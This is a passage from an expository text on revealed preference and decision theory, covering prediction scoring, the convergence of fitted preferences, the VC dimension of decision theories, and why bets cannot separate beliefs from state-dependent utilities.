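In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues also conclude from new experiments that noise can't explain either of Allais's effects. Their method doesn't assume a particular model of behaviour or of how noise affects choices. The evidence seems to favour a real effect near Allais's original numbers, with noise adding to it.

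Whether Felix's switches are errors or reflect his preferences hardly matters for predicting one choice, because the prediction fails either way. It matters more for predicting what he will do most of the time, because those predictions from independence are correct if the switches are errors but not if they reflect his preferences.

### Scoring predictions of different sizes

Counting correct predictions isn't enough to compare two sets of axioms, because a forecast that allows every outcome is always correct. In 1991 the economist Reinhard Selten gave an axiomatic argument for subtracting the size of the prediction from its hit rate:

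score = hit rate − area,

where the area is the share of all possible outcomes that the prediction allows. A forecast that allows everything has a hit rate of 1 and an area of 1, so it scores 0. A single-point forecast that is always right scores 1. If people chose outcomes completely at random, every forecast would score 0 on average.

Suppose 100 buyers make the same first two paint purchases as Carla and then spend ten coins at Wednesday's prices. The hits in this table are invented, but the forecasts are the ones the observer derived for Carla.

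| Assumption | Litres of blue | Area | Hits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a preference of any form | 0 to 10 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| homothetic | 2 to 8 | 0.6 | 85 | 0.25 |
| quasilinear in yellow, concave utility | 1 to 4 | 0.3 | 45 | 0.15 |
| quasilinear in blue, concave utility | 6 to 9 | 0.3 | 25 | −0.05 |

Predictions from homotheticity are wrong for 15 buyers, but they score best because they rule out two-fifths of the possible purchases. Predictions from quasilinearity in yellow are wrong for most of the buyers but still score higher than the forecast that is never wrong. Predictions from quasilinearity in blue score lower than they would if the buyers chose at random.

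Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford applied Selten's measure to revealed preference tests in 2011. For each household, the hit rate is 1 if its purchases satisfy GARP and 0 if they don't. The area is the share of possible purchases, given the same budgets, that would satisfy GARP. If 95% of households pass, but random purchases would pass 90% of the time, the average score is only 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. A high pass rate may therefore be due more to the budgets than to how the households chose.

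The measure is simple for choices between two options. Predicting one option has an area of ½, while making no prediction has an area of 1 and always counts as a hit. If the observer makes predictions for a share q of the pairs and a share h of those predictions are correct, the score is q × (h − ½). An additional axiom therefore raises the score exactly when the predictions it adds are right more than half the time.

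We can apply this to Allais's problem by using each person's first choice to predict the second. In the pooled data, independence predicts correctly 62% of the time and scores 0.12. Across the four experiments in the earlier table, its score ranges from −0.09 to 0.45.

Being right more than half the time is a weak test. An observer could pass it without any theory of preference by always predicting the more popular option. It is also too weak for anyone who loses more from a wrong prediction than they gain from a correct one. If a correct prediction earns one coin, a wrong one costs three and making none costs nothing, the added predictions are worth making only if more than 75% of them are right. Selten's measure also scores a near miss the same as a wild one, which matters when predicting quantities such as litres of paint.

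### Failing a test and predicting well

A theory can fail almost every exact test and still be useful for prediction. Chambers and colleagues tested maxmin expected utility, which is built on the two invariance axioms that gave the investor's exact forecast. In this theory, people who don't know the probabilities consider several possible sets of them and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst.

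The data came from an experiment by John Hey and Noemi Pace in which 129 people each made 76 decisions about how to divide 50 tokens between two events. The events concerned the colour of a ball drawn from a glass-sided box, in which a fan kept the balls moving so that nobody could count the colours and work out the odds. Chambers and colleagues split the decisions into six groups of 9 to 15 and tested each group separately. In each group, only 3% to 8% of participants passed. Subjective expected utility, in which people use a single set of probabilities, is a special case of the theory, so its pass rates can't have been higher.

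Yet Hey and Pace had found that subjective expected utility predicted choices nearly as well as its more general rivals. The two findings are compatible because a person can fail an exact test by misplacing one token, while a forecast that is off by one token is still good. The low pass rates also look less bad on Selten's measure, which gives a pass rate of 5% a slightly positive score if hardly any random divisions of the tokens would pass.

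When a record fails a test, the observer may want to know how badly each axiom fits. *Preference Regression* (Caradonna, 2023) proposes asking people which option they prefer and how much of some good, added to the worse option, would make it as attractive as the better one. Suppose someone says that bundle B beats A by 3 coins, C beats B by 2, and C beats A by 8. If preferences are quasilinear in money, the first two amounts must add up to the third, but they add up to only 5. The closest consistent amounts, by least squares, are 4, 3 and 7, each one coin from the stated amount. The observer can then also require concavity and see how much larger the errors become. Caradonna extends the method to many other invariance axioms by replacing the addition of money with another suitable transformation, such as mixing a lottery with the best prize.

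### Misfit from the person and from the formula

A formula for utility imposes much stronger restrictions than a single axiom. When the formula fits badly, *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences* (Halevy, Persitz and Zrill, 2018) gives a way to separate the formula's error from the person's inconsistency.

For each purchase, they calculate the least money that would have bought something equally good according to the formula. On Monday, Carla spent six coins on four litres of blue and one of yellow. If her utility were the product of the two amounts, she could have reached the same utility for about 5.66 coins, so she wasted 5.7% of her money. If her utility were the smaller of the two amounts, one litre of each would have been just as good and cost three coins, so she wasted half. The figures for Tuesday are the same. Since Carla's purchases satisfy GARP, some utility function implies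 no waste, so the waste calculated here is entirely due to error in the formula. For a buyer who violates GARP, the smallest waste that any utility function can achieve measures the inconsistency, and any additional waste under a particular formula measures the error in that formula.

Halevy and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment on investment, using a formula that lets people give extra weight to the better or the worse outcome. One participant was perfectly consistent, but the formula implied waste of about 13%. For another, who was inconsistent, it implied waste of less than 6%, about half of it due to the inconsistency. A researcher who looked only at GARP violations would have expected the formula to fit the first participant better.

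Restricting the family of utility functions can never reduce the misfit to choices already on record, because a larger family includes all the functions in the smaller one. But it can improve or worsen predictions of new choices, so Halevy and colleagues tested such predictions in an experiment. They asked 203 students to divide money between two risky assets 22 times. While each student was still in the laboratory, a computer fitted the same formula in two ways. One way minimised the implied waste. The other was a standard method that minimised the distance between actual and predicted investments. The computer then constructed nine choices between a safe and a risky portfolio for which the two fits gave different predictions.

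The waste-based fit predicted 54.0% of these 1,827 choices correctly, significantly better than chance. It was right at least seven times out of nine for 61 students and at most twice for 42. Its advantage was largest for the 29 students whom both fits described as elation seeking, and it predicted 62.5% of their choices correctly. The experiment included only choices on which the two fits disagreed, so these percentages don't measure how well the formula predicts in general. They do show that an observer who has settled on a formula must still decide how to fit it, and that this decision can reverse a prediction.

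### New people and new options

Zrill (2024), in *(Non-)Parametric Recoverability of Preferences and Choice Prediction*, compares a popular formula for decisions under risk with nonparametric bounds on indifference curves. The experiment has two parts, and the second can depend on a participant's earlier choices. Zrill treats the bounds' success as roughly the best any model could achieve, and finds that the formula does almost as well. This is a good result for formulas, since their structural assumptions often conflict with how people behave.

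A possible reason is that a restrictive model can't fit every irregularity in the data. If somebody misreads one question, a flexible method may treat the answer as a preference and use it to predict answers to similar questions, while a formula with one or two unknown constants barely changes. But the formula also misses real patterns that it doesn't allow for.

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) examined this trade-off with data from 44 groups of people in 14 papers. Participants had stated the sure amount of money they valued as much as a given lottery. The economic models were expected utility with one unknown constant and prospect theory with up to four. The flexible methods, both machine-learning algorithms, were a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and kernel regression, which relies most on similar past cases.

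When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested the methods on the same group, both algorithms beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, though not by much. Prospect theory's average error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

The ranking of the methods changed when they trained on one group and tested on another. They divided each error by the lowest error that any of the methods could achieve when fitted directly to the new group. With the best and worst 5% of cases left out, this ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest sometimes transferred as well as prospect theory, but it did much worse in its bad cases.

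Too much flexibility doesn't fully explain these failures. Thirty of the groups came from a study in 30 countries that used almost the same lotteries everywhere. Among these groups, the economic models and the algorithms had nearly identical transfer errors. The algorithms predicted new people's choices about as well as the models did, and did worse mainly when the lotteries were new.

Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with a person who places a value of $3 on a lottery with an even chance of $10 or nothing. A decision tree trained on this one answer predicts $3 for every lottery. Expected utility uses the answer to estimate how much the person dislikes risk. For a lottery that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, it predicts a little under $11, while the tree still predicts $3, less than the lottery's worst outcome. If the true answer is $11, expected utility is almost exactly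 right. Its prediction depends on the assumption that the same attitude to risk governs both answers, which the first answer can't test.

The lotteries used for training also mattered. In three groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the models were trained on one of these groups, the random forest's error was about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, according to Andrews and colleagues' simplest summary of the results. When they were trained on any other group, it was about 1.4 times as large. Training on three groups at a time also narrowed the gap between the algorithms and the economic models.

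## Whether more choices settle the preference

An observer can watch a person choose more often instead of assuming more about them. If there are only a few options, as with Ana's lunches, the observer can eventually see a choice from every pair and have nothing left to predict. But there are infinitely many bundles of paint and infinitely many lotteries, so even a very long record leaves most pairs unobserved. As the record grows, the preferences that fit it may become more and more alike, or the differences between them may persist.

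### Fitting every choice and still being wrong

In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021) consider an experimenter who offers a subject one pair of options after another. After each choice, the experimenter picks any preference that fits all the choices so far. Chambers and colleagues ask whether these fitted preferences approach the subject's own as the number of choices grows.

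One of their examples shows how this can fail. Suppose Gita is choosing the brightness of a lamp, from 0 (off) to 1 (full). She always prefers a brighter setting, but the observer doesn't know this and assumes only that her preference is continuous, meaning that a strict preference between two settings survives any small enough change in either. The observer asks about many settings, but never about 0.

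If the dimmest setting tested so far is 0.01, a utility function can fit all of Gita's choices by falling from 1 to 0 as the brightness rises from 0 to 0.01, then climbing steadily back to 1 at full brightness. But this function ranks "off" as high as full brightness. Each time the observer tests a dimmer setting, moving the dip closer to 0 restores the fit. The fitted preferences do converge, but to a ranking in which "off" is tied with every other setting, although Gita likes it least.

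The failure can be far worse. In *Preference Identification* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, Chambers and colleagues prove that whatever continuous preference the subject has, the experimenter can pick preferences that fit every choice so far but converge to total indifference. For the lamp, the observer could use a utility function that ranks the tested settings correctly but has a high peak and a deep trough between each tested setting and the next. As the tested settings fill the range, every setting has a peak and a trough close by, so the fitted ranking of two settings depends on tiny differences in brightness. In the limit, the fitted preference is indifferent between all settings, whatever Gita's taste.

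An infinite record would avoid this problem. If two continuous preferences agree on a set of options that comes arbitrarily close to every option, they agree everywhere. Gita's choices between all the non-zero settings would therefore determine where "off" ranks, but no finite number of those choices would.

### Conditions for convergence

The fitted preferences converge to Gita's, in the sense that Chambers and colleagues use, if two conditions hold:

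- whenever Gita ranks x at least as high as y, the fitted preferences eventually rank options ever closer to x at least as high as options ever closer to y
- whenever the fitted preferences keep doing this for some x and y, Gita ranks x at least as high as y

If Gita strictly prefers x to y, then after enough choices every fitted preference will also rank x above y. If she is indifferent between them, the fitted preferences may never show it, because they can keep ranking either one higher.

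To guarantee convergence, the tested options must come arbitrarily close to every option, and the experimenter must eventually offer every pair of tested options. Otherwise the subject's tastes over some region of options could remain unknown.

The experimenter must also consider only locally strict preferences. A preference is locally strict if, whenever x ranks at least as high as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and y for which the ranking is strict. This rules out total indifference and any other preference with a whole region of ties.

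Local strictness matters because a choice shows only that the chosen option is at least as good as the other. Suppose one preference ranks x at least as high as y, while a second ranks y strictly above x. If the first is locally strict, it ranks some x′ near x strictly above some y′ near y. By continuity, the second still ranks y′ strictly above x′, and both strict rankings hold for all pairs close enough to x′ and y′. The experiment eventually includes such a pair, and the subject's choice from it rules out one of the two preferences.

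Finally, the class of admissible preferences has to be closed, meaning that if preferences in the class converge, their limit is also in the class. The lamp example fails this condition because each fitted preference is locally strict but their limit is not. The limit ranks "off" at least as high as full brightness, yet no setting near "off" ranks strictly above any setting near full.

Under these conditions, and a technical one that bundles and lotteries satisfy, Chambers and colleagues prove that all fitted preferences converge to the same limit, whichever ones the experimenter picks. If the subject has a preference in the class, the limit is that preference. Each new choice can only remove preferences from the set that fits, and no two different preferences can both fit the whole infinite sequence of choices. For any two options that the subject strictly ranks, finitely many choices are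 therefore enough to predict which one the subject would choose, even if the experimenter never offers that pair.

More choices can settle a preference between bundles of goods if preferences are continuous and transitive and more of every good is strictly better. Carla, who has two ways of mixing paint, ranks (0.65, 2.6) above (2.5, 2.5) because it makes more usable paint. Varian's bounds got this ranking wrong, and no purchase could have revealed it. If an experimenter offers her (0.64, 2.56) or (2.52, 2.52), she takes the first, which makes 3.2 litres rather than 3.15. Since (0.65, 2.6) has more of both colours than the bundle she took, and (2.5, 2.5) has less of both than the one she left, the experimenter can predict that she would choose (0.65, 2.6) over (2.5, 2.5) without having offered her that pair.

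Some options have no natural direction of improvement. *Preference Identification* gives the example of school places, where it would be unreasonable to assume that everyone prefers the same school. For lotteries over such prizes, the experimenter can instead assume expected utility, because expected utility preferences, excluding total indifference, form a closed class of locally strict preferences.

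The experimenter doesn't need to assume a more specific axiom to reach the right answer eventually. If Carla's preference is homothetic, the fitted preferences converge to a homothetic one even if none of them is homothetic. If they converge to a preference that isn't homothetic, then hers isn't either. Transitivity is a partial exception. Birgit Grodal showed in 1974 that transitive preferences can converge to one with intransitive ties, so the fitted preference can be transitive at every stage of an endless record of choices even though the limit is intransitive. This can't happen if the choices come from a transitive preference in the class.

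### Fitting choices that contain mistakes

When people make mistakes, there may be no preference that fits all their choices. Chambers and colleagues propose selecting the preference in the class that disagrees with the fewest recorded choices. They prove that the probability of this estimate being far from the subject's preference falls to zero as the number of recorded choices grows.

Suppose Gita picks the option she prefers only 60% of the time. On average, her true preference then matches 60% of her choices, and a rival preference that differs from hers on a tenth of the pairs matches 58% (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). In a record of 100 choices, the two preferences disagree about roughly ten. The true one matches about six of those and the rival about four, a difference that chance can easily reverse. In 10,000 choices, they disagree about roughly 1,000, and the expected split is 600 to 400,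 which chance is very unlikely to reverse.

Unlike the standard logit models, the method does not require a formula for the mistakes. The frequency of mistakes can depend on the pair in any way, provided that the subject is always more likely to pick the better option than the worse one. Systematic mistakes can violate this condition. The proof also assumes that the experimenter draws the pairs at random from the whole range of options and almost never draws two options the subject likes equally.

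Chambers and colleagues also bound the number of choices needed. Suppose the experimenter wants the estimate to be within a distance η of the true preference, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Let r(η) be the smallest possible gap between the share of choices that the true preference matches and the share that any preference further away than η matches. In Gita's example, the gap to the rival is 0.02. For classes that are not too rich, in a sense explained below, the number of choices needed grows no faster than

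ln(1/δ) ÷ r(η)².

Halving the gap quadruples this figure, while cutting the risk of failure from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it.

The gap can shrink very quickly as the experimenter demands more accuracy. For expected utility with three prizes, halving the permitted error in the utilities multiplies the bound on the number of choices by at least 65,536. The bound is also very conservative. With three prizes, a gap of 0.02 and a 1% risk of failure, the explicit version in the proof requires about 700 million choices. The bound is therefore more useful for estimating how the required number of choices grows than for deciding how many to collect in an actual experiment.

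### How many choices an assumption saves

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is a standard machine-learning measure of how rich a class of preferences is. It is the largest number of questions an observer can choose so that every possible pattern of answers fits some preference in the class. No answers to such a set of questions can refute the theory that the preference belongs to the class, so a good fit is no evidence for it.

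Suppose Gita values every coin equally and assigns rain a fixed probability. If she can have three coins for certain or ten coins if it rains, her choice shows whether her probability is above or below 30%. If she is offered six certain coins instead of three, her choice shows whether it is above or below 60%. No probability fits somebody who takes the bet over six certain coins but not over three. For any two questions about rain, some pattern of answers is impossible in this way, so the VC dimension is 1.

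If the observer assumes only completeness and transitivity, the VC dimension is infinite, because when no two questions share an option, any set of answers is consistent with some complete and transitive preference. It remains infinite if the observer also assumes that more is better. Among bundles that each contain ten litres of paint in total, none has more of both colours than another, so the assumption does not restrict how they rank.

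Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, compare three theories of choice under uncertainty, all for people who value every coin equally. Under expected utility, the VC dimension grows linearly with the number of states of the world. They say it equals that number, but the rain example, which has two states, shows that it can be one lower.

Choquet expected utility replaces probabilities with weights, and the weight on "rain or snow" can exceed the sum of the weights on rain and on snow. Economists use it to describe people who dislike unknown odds. With ten possible states, there are 252 events that contain exactly five of them. None of these events includes another, so each event's weight can be above or below one half whatever the other weights are. An observer could ask, for all 252 events, whether the person would rather have a coin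 if the event happens or half a coin for certain, and any combination of answers would be consistent with the theory.

Maxmin expected utility, which evaluates each option using its worst-case probabilities, has an infinite VC dimension when there are at least three states. The set of probabilities a person considers could be a polygon with any number of corners, and the observer can devise questions whose answers each depend on whether one particular corner is included. With two states, the set is a line segment with two ends, and the VC dimension is 2.

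In *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (Chase and Prasad, 2018), the options are streams of payments, and people multiply each payment by a weight that falls with delay. If the weights can fall in any pattern, the VC dimension differs from the number of dates by at most one. Under exponential discounting, which multiplies the weight by the same factor δ for each period of delay, the VC dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of dates.

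To see why, suppose there are 1,025 dates. The difference in value between two streams is then a polynomial in δ of degree at most 1,024, so a person's answer to one question can change at most 1,024 times as δ rises from 0 to 1. The answers to n questions can therefore form at most 1,024n + 1 patterns. For fourteen questions, 16,384 patterns are conceivable, but at most 14,337 can occur.

| Theory | Example | VC dimension |
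|---|---|---|
| expected utility | 20 states | at most 20 |
| Choquet expected utility | 20 states | 184,756 to 1,048,577 |
| maxmin expected utility | 3 states | infinite |
| discounting, any falling weights | 1,025 dates | 1,024 to 1,026 |
| exponential discounting | 1,025 dates | 10 to 13 |

The stationarity of exponential discounting doesn't explain why the last figure is so small. Chase and Prasad find the same logarithmic growth for hyperbolic discounting, which is not stationary, and for quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which adds a second unknown number to treat the present differently. All three models describe a long list of weights with one or two numbers. However, having few unknown numbers doesn't guarantee a small VC dimension. Basu and Echenique note that some models with only one unknown number have an infinite VC dimension.

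Prior knowledge can similarly reduce the data an observer needs to learn how a decision-maker trades off the interests of different people. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) considers a family of rules for combining those people's utilities. With 100 people, the family's VC dimension is below 16 if the observer knows how much weight each person gets. If the weights are unknown, the upper bound on the VC dimension rises to about 5,300.

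The VC dimension determines how many choices the observer needs for reliable predictions. Suppose people choose without mistakes, and the observer wants to predict all but a share ε of new choices correctly, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The number of choices needed in the worst case is then roughly proportional to

(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε.

With 20 states, moving from expected utility to the Choquet theory makes the VC dimension more than 9,000 times as large. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of choices fixed in advance is enough to settle the preference. Nunez and Schneider (2024), in *On the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension and Learnability of the Hurwicz Decision Criterion*, show that some alternatives to expected utility avoid this problem. One is the Hurwicz criterion, which judges an option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes.

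An infinite VC dimension is consistent with the convergence theorems. The assumption that more is better guarantees convergence for each person, but some people's preferences take far longer to learn than others', and the observer cannot know beforehand how long any one person's will take. The sample-size guarantee also covers only new pairs drawn in the same way as the recorded ones, so it doesn't apply to new kinds of lotteries, on which the flexible algorithms in Andrews and colleagues' comparison did worst.

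An observer who can choose the questions may need far fewer of them. Suppose Gita discounts exponentially with a daily discount factor δ, and the observer offers her half a coin today or a whole coin tomorrow. Her answer shows whether δ is above or below one half. Each further question can halve the remaining range, so ten questions can narrow δ to a range less than 0.001 wide. Chase and Prasad point out that the number of questions needed for a given precision no longer depends on the number of dates.

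### What purchases reveal in the limit

The convergence theorems above are about choices between two options. In 1978 Andreu Mas-Colell proved a similar result for purchases. If the observed prices and budgets eventually cover the whole range, any preferences that fit the purchases converge to the buyer's own. The result requires that the buyer's purchases don't change too abruptly with income and that they meet a condition at the edges of the range. Without a limit on how abruptly purchases change with income, two different preferences can lead to the same purchases at all prices.

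*Exact inference from finite market data* (Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis, 2022) shows that if a buyer with smooth preferences strictly prefers x to y, a chain of revealed preferences from x to y appears after finitely many purchases. Roughly, preferences are smooth if more is better, indifference curves have no kinks, and a mixture of two equally good bundles is better than either.

The chain may have to be long. Suppose Ben ranks bundles of bread and cheese by the product of the two amounts, and so prefers nine portions of bread with two of cheese (18) to four of each (16). He buys the nine and two only when cheese costs 4.5 times as much as bread. If bread costs one coin, he spends 18 coins, but four of each would have cost 22, so the purchase doesn't show which he prefers. The observer needs a chain of purchases through intermediate bundles, where each bundle is cheaper than the one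 before it at the prices Ben paid for the earlier one. The shortest such chain has five purchases. If the alternative were four portions of bread and 4.49 of cheese, with a product of 17.96, the shortest chain would have 295.

As Kübler and colleagues point out, no fixed number of purchases is enough to settle the preference between every pair, because some pairs will always be too close to a tie. For any limited range of prices and any margin of error, however, some finite number of observations is enough to forecast, within that margin, what the buyer would purchase at all of those prices.

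An observer may be able to recover preferences without seeing who buys what. Kübler and colleagues also consider a market in which the observer knows only what each person owns at the start and the prices at which supply equals demand. When one person's income changes and prices stay the same, the change in total demand shows how that person's purchases respond to income. Under some conditions, enough observations of this kind reveal all of each person's strict preferences.

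The method can fail if incomes vary only within a limited range. For example, when two people have the same homothetic preference, their total demand would not change if one always bought a little more of some good and the other a little less. Kübler and colleagues say their results show when inference is possible in principle. The results assume exact measurements and people who never make mistakes, so researchers can't apply them directly to real data.

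### Why utility is harder to recover

Fitted utility functions may not converge to the right function even when the fitted preferences are exactly right. Ana's ranking of soup, salad, curry and sandwich fits the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1. It also fits 1.4, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1, and 1.04, 1.03, 1.02 and 1.01. Every function in this sequence represents her ranking, but all four utilities approach 1, so the limit represents total indifference.

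*Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that this kind of failure occurs even under expected utility, where the utilities of prizes are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Decision theorists often take this uniqueness to show that choices identify the utilities. Chambers and colleagues argue that uniqueness isn't enough when the data are finite, because the zero and unit can keep shifting as more choices are observed. Requiring every vector of utilities to have the same norm does not prevent this.

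For lotteries over money, utilities converge if the fitted preferences converge to the right one, provided the observer fixes the utility of the lowest payment at 0 and of the highest at 1, and assumes that a better chance of higher payments is never worse. In theories that also include beliefs about uncertain events, the beliefs converge too. The observer can instead measure a lottery by the sure amount of money that the person finds equally good, which leaves no zero or unit to choose. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) shows that if a buyer only ever buys finitely many different bundles, the best-fitting utility function converges once the observer fixes its value at one of them.

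Chambers and colleagues measure the value of a bundle by the amount x for which the person would be equally happy with the bundle or with x of every good. Under Ben's product formula, nine portions of bread and two of cheese are worth the same to him as about 4.24 portions of each. For classes of preferences with a finite VC dimension, they also bound the error in this measure when people make mistakes. If there are two goods and the measure cannot change too steeply from one bundle to the next, halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many choices. Under their bound for homothetic preferences, it takes 256 times as many.

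## What stays hidden when every choice is known

The convergence theorems give conditions under which a growing record of choices converges to a person's whole ranking. If an observer knew that ranking and the person never made a mistake, the observer could predict what the person would choose from any set of options someone could offer. The observer still wouldn't know how strongly the person feels about the options or, when outcomes are uncertain, what the person believes.

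### What utility numbers mean

When Ana chooses between lunches she is sure to get, any numbers in the right order describe her choices. Her choices between gambles narrow the numbers down. Suppose she likes soup best and curry least, and is as happy with a salad as with a 75% chance of soup and a 25% chance of curry. If she maximises expected utility, salad's utility must lie three-quarters of the way from curry's to soup's. The observer can still set curry at 0 and soup at 1, which puts salad at 0.75, or curry at 10 and soup at 30, which puts salad at 25. Squaring the first set gives 0, 0.5625 and 1. These numbers rank the lunches correctly, but using them to calculate expected utility wrongly predicts that Ana would give up a salad for a 60% chance of soup and a 40% chance of curry.

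Ana's choices fix a percentage like this for every lunch. Once the observer assigns numbers to the best and worst lunches, these percentages determine the numbers for all the others. If the averages of two utility functions u and v both rank gambles as Ana does, then v = au + b for some constants a > 0 and b. This is a positive affine transformation, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Ana's choices between gambles can't separate how much she likes each dish from her attitude to risk. Changing curry for salad might please her three times as much as changing salad for soup. Or salad might feel exactly halfway between curry and soup, and she might dislike risk enough to want a 75% chance of soup before she gives up the salad. The observer could also square the expected utility of every gamble, on the scale from 0 to 1, without changing how any two gambles rank. The new scores would fit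 her choices equally well, even though a gamble's score would no longer be the average of its prizes' scores.

The observer could ask Ana which change would please her more. But Baccelli (2015) notes in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that decision theorists generally regard such comparisons as incompatible with the revealed preference framework.

Utilities can't be compared between people because each person's scale has its own zero and unit. Suppose we set each person's worst lunch at 0 and best at 1, and find that the last bowl of soup would raise Ana's utility by 0.25 and Ben's by 0.4. Doubling all of Ana's numbers changes none of her choices but raises her gain to 0.5. Keeping both scales from 0 to 1 means assuming that the gap between worst and best matters equally to both people. Offers of money don't show who would gain more either, since Ben may offer more for the soup because he is richer.

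The economist John Harsanyi, who defended comparisons of utility between people, accepted evidence beyond choices. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) quote his 1955 remark that other people's utility has two indicators, their actual choices and their expressions of satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

### How beliefs and values mix

Hugo bets on tomorrow's weather. Each bet pays him r coins if it rains and d coins if it stays dry. If he gives rain a probability of 1/2 and values a coin equally in either weather, a bet is worth ½r + ½d to him.

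Now suppose he gives rain a probability of only 1/4, but a coin is worth three times as much to him when it rains, perhaps because he will want a taxi. The same bet is worth ¼ × 3r + ¾ × d = ¾r + ¾d. Either way, he prefers the bet with the larger r + d. Many other combinations of belief and value give the same ranking.

| Probability of rain | Value of a coin in rain, if it is 1 in dry weather | Value of the bet |
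|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | ½r + ½d |
| 1/4 | 3 | ¾r + ¾d |
| 1/10 | 9 | 9/10 r + 9/10 d |
| 9/10 | 1/9 | 1/10 r + 1/10 d |

The same thing happens with any number of states of the world and any utility function for money. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the general formula. If a person has probability p(s) and utility uₛ in each state s, the observer can substitute any other probabilities q(s), as long as none is zero, and replace each uₛ with

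uₛ × p(s) ÷ q(s).

The product of probability and utility stays the same in every state, so the value of every bet does too. A similar ambiguity arises when an observer infers an agent's rewards from its actions, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

The resulting errors can be large. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a paralysed man who may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she may value money far more if he is well enough to enjoy it with her. In the example, she actually thinks he has a 10% chance, so her indifference means that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers.

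### Savage's convention

Leonard Savage's theory, the standard account of inferring beliefs from bets, avoids the ambiguity by using the utility function that gives each prize the same value in every state, if one exists. For Hugo, this selects the first row of the table.

Robert Aumann challenged this approach in a letter to Savage dated 8 January 1971 and published in 1987. He asked about a man whose wife is seriously ill. Savage conceded that the problem was serious, but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

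Savage's axioms exclude some cases in which the value of money depends on which state occurs. Baccelli develops Aumann's example into four versions. Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her, and x dollars are worth x to him if she lives.

| Mr Smith if his wife dies | Value of x dollars | How his bets look |
|---|---|---|
| cautious | √x | the event he prefers to bet on changes with the size of the prize |
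| ascetic | −x | he would rather bet on something impossible than on her death |
| devastated | the same for every x | he seems certain that she will live |
| downhearted | x/2 | he seems to overrate her chances |

Suppose the cautious Mr Smith thinks his wife is equally likely to live or die. For a prize of $100, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives (expected utility 10) than on her death (expected utility 5). For a prize of $9, he would rather bet on her death (1.5 against 0.9). This reversal violates one of Savage's axioms, and the ascetic's bets violate another.

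The devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy all the axioms. If the downhearted one thinks death and survival equally likely, Savage's convention assigns survival twice the probability of death. Satisfying the axioms therefore shows only that the bets fit some utility function in which money has the same value in every state. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that bets can't establish that this function is the person's own. According to Baccelli, the only safe conclusion about beliefs is that someone whose choices depend on what happens in an event must give that event a probability above zero.

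The economist Edi Karni has pressed this objection for decades. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated it in 1990 with bets in dollars and yen. Suppose a trader is indifferent between winning a dollar if exports rise and winning a dollar if they fall. If dollars have the same value to her in both cases, her probability for a rise is 1/2. Suppose also that a foreign coin, the crown, will be worth three dollars if exports rise and one dollar if they fall. She is then indifferent between one crown if they rise and three crowns if they fall. An observer who assumes that crowns have a constant value would put her probability for a rise at 3/4. Both assumptions satisfy Savage's axioms and fit all her bets, so the probability the observer infers depends on which currency is assumed to have constant value.

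*The shape of incomplete preferences* calls the assignment of state-independent utilities "arbitrary and untestable". Defenders of the assignment correctly reply that the choice of utilities makes no difference to predictions about bets, but it does matter when somebody wants to know the belief itself. If Mr Smith is a surgeon, his wife may want his expert opinion before she agrees to the operation, and the downhearted husband's bets would make it look safer than he thinks it is.

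Even with a convention in place, bets may reveal little about belief and value separately. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) tests how well a statistical model recovers beliefs and utilities from choices under uncertainty. The estimates of both are imprecise, and errors in one tend to accompany errors in the other.

### Ways to separate belief from value

An observer who only wants to predict bets can use the products of probability and value without separating the two. Separating them requires more evidence or another assumption.

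Savage suggested to Aumann that the prizes be described more fully. "$50" becomes "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed", which can have different values. But Savage's theory requires a person to rank every assignment of prizes to states, including one that delivers "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation fails. Baccelli objects to these impossible options, and also objects that the new descriptions rule out by definition the dependence the observer wanted to study.

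Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, avoid impossible prizes. The person ranks ordinary bets and also lotteries over combinations such as "rain and one coin", with stated probabilities for every combination. Because the chance of rain is given in each lottery, the person's belief about rain doesn't affect how they rank the lotteries. Suppose Hugo doesn't mind rain in itself. If he ranks "rain and one coin" equal to "dry and three coins", a coin is worth three times as much to him in rain. The observer can then divide this value out of his bets and conclude that his probability of rain is 1/4. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) also extends what the person has to rank to include distributions over what would happen under each possible decision.

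No bookmaker can offer Hugo the choice between "rain and one coin" and "dry and three coins", because he would be choosing the weather. The observer has to ask him which he prefers. Baccelli argues that if a person can't influence the event, any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. If the person can influence it, as an archer can influence whether an arrow hits the target, an approach that Jacques Drèze began in 1961 uses that influence as further evidence.

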